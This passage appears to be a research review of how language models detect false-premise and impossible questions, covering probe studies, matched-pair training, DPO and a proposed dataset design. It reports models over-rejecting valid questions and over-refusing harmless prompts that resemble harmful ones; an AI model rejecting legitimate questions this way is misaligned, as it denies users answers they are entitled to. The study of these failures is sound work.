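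In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, which suggested that the prompts' wording revealed their labels.

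They then had a language model replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83 to 100%. The probes also missed many harmful prompts. When trained on one collection, they detected fewer than half of the harmful prompts in two others, and in some cases almost none.

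### What matched pairs cancel

Matched pairs reduce this problem. Suppose the activations for a question are the sum of a part that depends on the template and topic, *c*, and a part that depends on the premise, *f* if it is false and *t* if it is true. Subtracting the true question from the false one gives:

(*c* + *f*) − (*c* + *t*) = *f* − *t*

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels the template and topic only approximately in a real model, because the effects of a template and a name don't simply add up. The subtraction also keeps everything else that differs within the pair, such as the identity or fame of the swapped name.

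Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used this method on statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He read the activations at the full stop, which is the same in both. When he left out the full stop, the statements ended in different words, and the direction separated true from false slightly better than chance (0.534 on average) before the model had done any processing. That early separation can only reflect the words.

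With the full stop, the direction reached an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The AUC was only 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts. The model had completed 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini concludes that when a model doesn't know a fact, its activations for the true and false versions overlap.

This is plausible, since a model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare the statement with. But he compared two datasets that also differ in other ways, rather than splitting one dataset into known and unknown facts. Among three sizes of Qwen2.5, the AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.831 as the share of correct completions rose from 28% to 38%. That fits his explanation, though the larger models may also separate the statements better for other reasons.

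A direction built from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked true and false negated statements in the wrong order. It seems to have tracked whether the subject and the last word belong together, regardless of the negation. A premise detector that used such a direction might reject "Why didn't James Watt invent the airplane?", even though its premise is true. Combining this direction with one built from negated statements raised the score on negated statements to 0.954.

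### Impossible maths and code

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on questions. Du and Hu wrote 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts, with one answerable and one impossible prompt in each pair. The impossible maths prompts required calculations like 84 ÷ 0 or the inverse of a matrix that has none. The impossible Python prompts contained expressions that raise an error or never finish running.

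These are false-premise questions in the strict sense, because asking for the value of 84 ÷ 0 presupposes that it has one. Models often answer anyway, for example by giving 0 as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and subject, they found the 100 directions in which the activations for answerable prompts varied most and removed these directions from all the activations. They then built a direction from the difference in averages and tested it on new prompts. The table gives the mean AUC over the 22 combinations of model and subject.

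| What the probe reads | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| All the activations | 0.907 |
| Only the 100 directions in which answerable prompts vary most | 0.890 |
| Everything except those directions | 0.939 |

The scores in the last row ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. Du and Hu interpret the removed part as topic, surface form and sentence structure. But that part separates the two kinds of prompt almost as well by itself, so either it contains more than surface form, or surface form predicts many of the labels. Removing it also leaves in features that appear only in impossible prompts, because answerable prompts don't vary in them.

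In the appendix's controls, prompt length alone was no better than chance at separating impossible from answerable prompts in either maths or code (0.498 for both). The direction also predicted difficulty poorly. It separated hard answerable prompts from easy ones with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.96 for impossible and answerable prompts.

For a separate set of school maths problems, length alone was almost enough to tell which ones had an answer. On a subset matched for length, the probe still scored 0.799.

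There is no word-count baseline, however, and some categories seem to need one. Questions in one category ask for the greatest common divisor or least common multiple of numbers such as 6 and π. The probe scored 1.000 on this category for all eight models in an earlier group, but a classifier could do the same by looking for symbols like π.

Matrices are a better test because whether a matrix has an inverse depends on how its entries relate to each other. Scores on the matrix test ranged from 0.55, close to chance, to 0.96. The best models therefore seem to represent the impossibility itself, while the weakest may rely mostly on how the prompt looks.

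### From impossible sums to false premises

Even a perfect probe for impossible arithmetic might not detect false premises in general. A model can identify 84 ÷ 0 as impossible from the prompt and a rule of arithmetic. The question "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" contains nothing impossible or even odd, so to detect the false premise, the model has to recall who invented the airplane.

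Du and Hu tested this by applying the directions from impossible maths to 1,374 questions from FalseQA, the hand-edited pairs described earlier. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models, so in some of them the direction was only slightly better than chance. For their main results, they used a version of AUC that scores a direction just as highly when it points the wrong way. If they used it here too, the lowest score might mean that the direction ranked true premises slightly above false ones.

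They use FalseQA to find the limits of their result rather than as a clean benchmark. They repaired punctuation and capital letters, and reworded one of two identical questions that had opposite labels ("How to light and put out the fire at the same time?"). Length is only a weak cue in the cleaned questions (AUC 0.526), but they again include no word-count baseline.

FalseQA also contains contradictions such as "How to sit down while walking?", which are more like impossible sums than false facts are. Scoring the contradictions and the false facts separately would show whether the signal extends to facts.

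Other studies found limited transfer to ordinary questions. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built directions from questions that a given passage did or didn't answer. They adjusted the cutoff for each new dataset and measured F1, which combines misses and false alarms. F1 was 71 to 79% on SelfAware, a set that includes philosophical and subjective questions, but only 59 to 62% on CREPE's Reddit questions.

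Wagner trained probes on the same two datasets in five models and compared them with a classifier that only counted words:

| Questions | AUC from word counts | AUC from probes |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.87 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CREPE | 0.59 | 0.69–0.78 |

The probes look far better on SelfAware than on CREPE, but most of that success could come from wording. CREPE gives better evidence of an internal signal for false premises because its wording reveals much less, and the probes still beat word counts by 0.10 to 0.19. Word counts can miss some cues, so the probes' true advantage over wording may be smaller.

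### Registering an error and still answering

Du and Hu argue that models often recognise an impossible prompt but fail to act on it. They compared their direction with one that other researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular, so the two signals are largely separate. The cosine was about as low in models that hadn't yet had instruction training.

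In the four models whose replies Du and Hu examined most closely, between 31% and 58% of the replies to impossible prompts pointed out the problem. Weak recognition could still explain part of the failure, because the prompts that a model flagged tended to score higher on the impossibility direction than those it answered. The low cosine is also weak evidence on its own because, as Du and Hu acknowledge, a model could have other ways of declining.

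The direction does affect behaviour. Adding it to Mistral-7B's activations, or subtracting it, changed the relevant replies 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a random direction did. But a direction can change behaviour without improving judgement. At full strength, Lavi and colleagues' direction made models decline 97% of unanswerable questions but also 95% of answerable ones.

Wagner's results on CREPE suggest that both kinds of mismatch occur. Wagner tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with true ones, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to point out false assumptions. A probe flagged 35% of the questions as suspicious.

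| | False premises | True premises |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged with the ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Challenged when told to look for errors | 74% | 57% |
| Challenged when told to look for errors, and flagged by the probe | 42% | 14% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model answered every false-premise question as asked, although the probe had flagged at least 42% of them. When instructed to look for errors, the model raised many false alarms. About three quarters of these were on questions the probe had not flagged, so the model had no strong internal sign of an error there.

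The probe is far from perfect, and it apparently read activations from the ordinary prompt, so it could have missed a signal that appears only after the new instruction. Using it to decide when to give the instruction would still increase the share of the model's challenges that are justified. If 13% of questions had false premises, that share would be about 31%, compared with 16% if the model always received the instruction.

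### An experiment on template-trained detectors

These models hadn't been trained to reject a particular format, so the results don't show what happens inside one that has. An experiment on the invention questions could find out:

1. Fine-tune two copies of a model, one with only false invention questions and the other with matched true ones as well.
2. Keep only the facts that both copies get right when asked directly.
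3. In each copy, build a probe from matched pairs about other subjects in other formats, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.
4. Apply the probe to invention questions in the trained format and in new ones, and compare its scores with the replies.

In step 3, the true-premise and false-premise questions should have the same mix of rebuttals and normal answers. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect that the model is about to object, which would make every rebuttal look like recognition of a false premise.

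| Question | Reply | Probe score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod? | Denies it | Like a true premise | The format triggers the denial without a signal of falsity |
| When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod? | Denies it | Like a false premise | Training has changed the signal itself |
| What year saw James Watt's invention of the airplane? | Gives a year | Like a false premise | The model registers the error but still answers |
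| What year saw James Watt's invention of the airplane? | Gives a year | Like a true premise | The model misses the error |

The copy trained on both kinds of question shows what the scores look like without the shortcut. Removing the probe's direction from the activations would be a further test. If the model still denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod, the denial would not depend on that direction.

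A search found no published experiment of this kind. Murray and colleagues retrained models on different numbers of invention questions but measured only the models' replies. The Qwen model that learned to reject every true-premise question about cancer would also be a good model to test, because its replies already show the failure.

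## Which changes to training data weaken shortcuts?

The most direct remedy for a format shortcut is to train on matched pairs, because the format then carries no information about the label. Hu and colleagues did this in 2023 with the 1,187 training pairs in FalseQA. Their models learned to tell most true premises from false ones, but also began to reject valid ordinary questions.

### Training on matched pairs

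Hu and colleagues first trained models from three families to label each question as having a true or false premise. OPT is a family of open models resembling GPT-3, T5 is an older family that turns one text into another, and MACAW is T5 with further training on question answering. The table gives their accuracy on the test pairs, where chance is 50%.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
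|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (350 million to 2.7 billion parameters) | 65.1% | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| T5 (up to 11 billion) | 75.4% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| MACAW (up to 11 billion) | 76.7% | 82.6% | 86.6% |

Accuracy also rose with more pairs, by roughly the same amount each time the number of pairs doubled. With 256 pairs, the three largest of the six models in this test passed 70%. Larger models store more facts, so they should do better if they are checking premises, but they may also be better at picking up cues in the edited words.

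Next, the researchers trained models to label the question and reply to it. Each reply began with either "tricky question" and an explanation of the error, or "true question" and a normal answer. The label is only two words of a longer reply, so ordinary training gives it little weight. Adding a separate penalty for wrong labels raised the largest MACAW model's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.1%.

Hu and colleagues then tested these models on science exam questions from ARC-DA. MACAW misclassified 12.6% of them as tricky, and OPT-2.7B misclassified 33.2%. To fix this, they mixed ARC-DA questions into the training, a technique called data replay. They added a batch of ARC-DA questions to every batch of FalseQA questions but kept the same ARC-DA batch for 30 batches in a row, so MACAW was trained on only 80 different ordinary questions and OPT on 96.

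| Model and training data | FalseQA accuracy | True FalseQA questions rejected | Science questions rejected | Quality of science answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B, before training on pairs | 54% | 1% | 0% | 55 |
| MACAW-11B, all pairs | 87% | 15% | 12.6% | 32 |
| MACAW-11B, all pairs and ordinary questions | 87% | 12% | 1.4% | 49 |
| OPT-2.7B, before training on pairs | 50% | 4% | 0.1% | 39 |
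| OPT-2.7B, all pairs | 75% | 25% | 33.2% | 21 |
| OPT-2.7B, all pairs and ordinary questions | 75% | 27% | 3.5% | 35 |

The rejection rates for true FalseQA questions are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rates. Replay barely reduced accuracy on FalseQA, but it didn't fully restore the quality of the science answers. Rejections alone don't explain the earlier drop in quality, because MACAW's F1 would have fallen only to about 48 if it had answered the other 87% of questions as well as before. Perhaps it had started to write longer answers like those in FalseQA, which overlap less with short reference answers.

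### What the ordinary questions added

Pairing questions that have false premises with similar questions that don't breaks the link between format and label within a dataset. But half the questions in FalseQA have false premises, so adding ordinary questions to the training data is what teaches a model that false premises are much rarer elsewhere.

Ordinary questions can't replace the pairs, though. The training data for the Qwen model that rejected every true-premise question about cancer included ordinary ARC-DA questions but no true-premise questions about cancer.

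The table also gives a reason to doubt that replay made the models better at checking facts. OPT's false alarm rate fell by 30 percentage points on science questions but rose slightly on FalseQA questions with true premises. Hu and colleagues took the ordinary questions for training and testing from the same collection, so the models may have learned to recognise exam questions and answer them. A test on ordinary questions from another source would help settle this.

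After replay, MACAW still rejected six of the science questions in all three training runs. Hu and colleagues think a person might reasonably reject them too. Their view is defensible for a question that describes volcanoes as constructive, but not for "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?", to which the model replied that the fourth planet is the Moon.

### Balancing formats, templates and names

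The developer also needs questions with true premises in every format that the model learns to reject, because ordinary questions in other formats don't correct a rule that rejects one particular format. The evidence for this is good, since Murray and colleagues found that adding true invention questions made Tülu 3 deny fewer true inventions. These questions are easy to produce from templates, because the developer already has the true fact behind each false one. Finding the formats is harder, because the developer has to search the whole training mix and not just the dataset that teaches rebuttals.

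Using varied templates within each topic should make it harder for a model to associate a grammatical pattern with that topic. Shaib and colleagues recommend this, but their experiments measured the problem without testing this solution. Each added template needs examples with both true and false premises, or the template itself becomes another cue. Developers also have to check that each rewording keeps the original presupposition.

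Swapping names only between people of similar popularity should stop a model from treating obscurity as a sign of falsehood. A developer could group people by how often their Wikipedia pages are viewed and swap names within each group. A search found no training experiment that tests this. The restriction leaves fewer swaps available. The training set also needs true premises about obscure people, and a model trained to answer questions about facts it never learned may learn to guess.

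None of these steps stops a detector from just checking whether two names go together. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data that uses negation to address this. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is labeled honest and "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia" deceptive. The labels are reversed when South Africa replaces Russia. A detector that only associates Krasnodar with Russia gets half of these statements wrong. Negation also works in questions. "Why isn't Pluto classed as a planet?" has a true premise, which becomes false if Mars replaces Pluto.

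A developer should also keep some templates entirely out of training and use them for testing. This helps show whether the other changes have weakened a shortcut, though it doesn't weaken one itself. Randomly splitting the questions can't replace this, because every template would probably appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out templates makes the training set less varied.

### Contrasting a good reply with a bad one

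The remedies described so far change the questions, while preference training changes what the model learns from each question by pairing it with a good reply and a bad one. For "When did Alfred Nobel invent dynamite?", the good reply gives a date and the bad one denies that he invented it. For the question about Watt and the airplane, the good reply corrects the error and the bad one gives a year.

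Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, tested a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) on questions about images. For each question, let Δ be the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad one. DPO minimises:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ<sub>new</sub> − Δ<sub>old</sub>))

Here "old" is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the new model favours the good reply more strongly than the old model did.

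Their questions come in matched pairs, such as "Can you see cat and door frame?" and "Can you see cat and pillar?" for a picture with no pillar. The test is multiple choice, and the model must pick the answer that also says what is really there. It must answer both questions in a pair correctly, which would happen 4% of the time by guessing. The table compares ways of training InternVL-3.5-8B, an open model that takes images as input. The "what" questions describe an object wrongly while asking about something else, so they are false-premise questions in the sense used here.

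| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Good replies only, false questions | 47.4% | 59.7% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Good replies only, true and false questions | 37.5% | 49.5% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| DPO, false questions | 75.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| DPO, true and false questions | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

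With DPO, adding questions with true premises improved every score. With ordinary fine-tuning on good replies, it lowered three of the four scores, so balancing the questions doesn't guarantee a better detector. Most of the training replies came from templates beginning with "Yes" or "No", and the fine-tuned model may have learned to copy that form at the expense of detecting false premises. Fine-tuning only on questions with false premises gave the best score on "what" questions, better than DPO's.

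Xiao and colleagues also trained the model on one type of question at a time. Training only on "what" questions improved all four scores, which suggests that some of the skill carries over between question types. Training only on relations raised the score on relations to 66.7% but lowered the score on objects from 74.2% to 69.2%.

Transfer can also fail badly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports training a model on 12,000 instructions about images, half of them with false premises, then testing it on valid questions about images that couldn't support an answer. After the training, the model's "mirage rate", a measure of how often it answered anyway, had risen from 45% to 74%. The researchers ran this training only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

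DPO needs a bad reply for every question, and Xiao and colleagues used up to 160,000 examples. To check for excessive rejection, they ran six general benchmarks on four models, and average scores rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Those benchmarks are a rather indirect test of false alarms. It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to facts a model must recall, because the models in this study could check each premise against the picture.

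### Changing the replies

The wording of the training replies can also encourage shortcuts. The best evidence is from *Refuse without Refusal*, a September 2026 study of safety refusals. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests.

They then tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered one set of these questions.

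| Training replies to harmful requests | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| A refusal sentence, then the reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusal sentences, then the reasons | 55% |
| The reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that avoid naming the request | 66% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% |

A polite opening with no hint of refusal did almost as much damage as an explicit refusal. Varying the refusal sentence helped, but not as much as removing it. In all six cases, the model complied with only 2 to 6% of the harmful requests in two other tests, so dropping the fixed opening reduced safety only slightly.

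A likely reason is that a language model writes from left to right. If every refusal starts the same way, the model can learn to choose that opening from a few words in the request, before it has written anything about what the person wants. Consistent with this, models trained with the refusal sentence were more certain of their first word and more influenced by a risky word such as "kill".

In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal sentence only to replies to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, and its answers on most other subjects changed little. The results for "money" are less convincing because the model answered fewer money questions whichever word the researchers chose.

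A search found no similar experiment on false premises, but the stock wording of the rebuttals in Tülu 3's data has the same weakness. Developers could instead start both kinds of reply with the relevant fact. The reply about Watt might begin "The Wright brothers flew the first successful airplane in 1903", and the one about Nobel "Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867". The model would then have to recall who did what before it agreed or disagreed with the user. Naming the error also suits readers, who preferred such replies in Kim and colleagues' study.

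### The case against relying on pairs

Training on minimally edited examples, called counterfactual augmentation, has had mixed results in other language tasks. Pairing each example with its edited version can lead a model to ignore features it needs along with the shortcuts.

Suppose a simple classifier gives each question a score, with a high score meaning "false premise":

score = *w*₁ × (edited words) + *w*₂ × (shared words)

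We can code the edited words as +1 in the false question and −1 in the true one, and the shared words as 1 in both. Their weights, *w*₁ for the edited words and *w*₂ for the shared words, start at zero. To fit the false question, training raises both weights. To fit the true one, it must lower the score, so it raises *w*₁ again but lowers *w*₂ by the same amount. The two changes to *w*₂ cancel, so it stays at zero.

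Pairs remove a template cue, but they also remove anything useful in the shared words, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *PairCFR*. If the swaps change only the inventor, this classifier learns to distrust certain inventors regardless of what they are said to have invented.

Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for this effect in natural language inference. They sorted the edits in an existing dataset by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, half of them original and half edits of a single type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 unedited examples.

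| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Replaced words | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| Inserted words | 68% | 79% | 55% |

Training on each kind of edit helped models with edits of the same kind but hurt them on the others. Broader edits, in which people replaced whole phrases, transferred better. When Joshi and He kept the training data at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

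They also proved that, in a simple linear model where the genuine and misleading signals are equally strong, training on edits is worse than using no edits if the edits change less than about 77% of the genuine signal. The exact figure depends on their assumptions, but edits may need to be thorough to help.

Adding more edited data did not solve the problem, and beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better results on the new dataset. Edits also strengthened the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy on examples designed to catch this shortcut fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that adding edited data had no advantage over adding a similar amount of unedited data, though it recommends edited examples for testing.

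Later work is more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues added a second training objective that pushes the model's internal representation of each example away from those of its edited version and of unrelated examples with a different label. This encourages the model to rely on more than the edited words. Their method beat the alternatives on three of four new datasets in both inference and sentiment analysis, although some of the gains were small. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that edits written by a language model generally made topic classifiers more robust across languages.

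These experiments mostly used small classifiers and tested whether edits improve performance on new data in general. Removing one known format cue is a narrower goal, and pairs are well suited to it. But swapping a single name is about the least varied edit possible, so name swaps shouldn't be the only pairs in the training set.

### A worked specification

A small training set could combine these remedies as follows. The design is untested as a whole, and the quantities are only a reasonable starting point.

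Most of the pairs come from blocks of four questions, built from two true facts:

- When did Leonardo da Vinci paint the *Mona Lisa*? (true)
- When did Vincent van Gogh paint *The Starry Night*? (true)
- When did Leonardo da Vinci paint *The Starry Night*? (false)
- When did Vincent van Gogh paint the *Mona Lisa*? (false)

Each name appears once under each label, as in the earlier set about Watt and the Wright brothers. The edits change the person in some pairs and the work in others, so the model needs to use both to label every example correctly. Within each block, the two people should be about equally well known, and so should the two works. Half the blocks should be about less famous people.

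The blocks cover five relations: painters, novelists, film directors, architects and inventors. Each relation has eight training templates, and each template has three blocks, for a total of 120 blocks.

| Part of the training set | False premises | True premises |
|---|---|---|
| 120 blocks of four | 240 | 240 |
| 60 users' questions with false premises, each with an edited true version | 60 | 60 |
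| 20 pairs containing a negation | 20 | 20 |
| Ordinary questions from several sources | 0 | 1,860 |
| Total | 320 | 2,180 |

About 13% of the questions have false premises, the same share as in the sample of chatbot questions. For comparison, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic ones in a stage of safety training. The 60 users' questions should come from the same sources as the ordinary ones, so that a model can't tell a question's label from its style alone. They also add errors that name swaps can't produce, such as references to events that never happened.

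The developer would then prepare the data in five steps:

1. Ask the model directly about each fact, for example who painted *The Starry Night*, and keep only facts it gets right five times out of five.
2. Check every false premise by hand, and screen the ordinary questions for false premises too.
3. Remove any question that appears under both labels.
4. Write replies that start with the relevant fact and share no stock phrase. For preference training, add a bad reply to each question.
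5. Train a word-count classifier and a masked-template classifier on the blocks, keeping each block whole when splitting the data. If either scores well above 50%, look for the cue and remove it.

The tests must use material that the model has not trained on. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains on 250 seemingly toxic prompts from the XSTest benchmark, then uses XSTest's 250 seemingly toxic prompts to measure excessive refusals. These appear to be the same prompts, so a good score could come from memory.

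| Test | Size | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New facts in the training templates | 100 blocks | The model memorised the training facts |
| The same new facts in two unseen templates per relation | 100 blocks | It relies on the wording |
| Composers, a relation absent from training | 100 blocks | It relies on the topic |
| Ordinary questions from a source absent from training | 1,000 questions | It rejects too readily |

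The first two tests use the same facts, so a clear drop from the first to the second would suggest that the wording was the cause. The developer should report pair accuracy on the blocks separately for famous and less famous people. A hundred blocks contain 200 separate pairs, so a pair accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about six points. A false-alarm rate of 2% on the ordinary questions would have a margin of about one point.

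The developer could train two more versions of the model to find out which parts of the data help. One would be trained with ordinary questions in place of the matched true ones, and the other without the ordinary questions. Each version needs several training runs, because MACAW's false-alarm rate on science questions had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across three runs. If 13% of users' questions have false premises, and a missed false premise matters as much as a false alarm, a version with a false-alarm rate one point higher must catch at least 6.7 points more of the false premises to be worth using.
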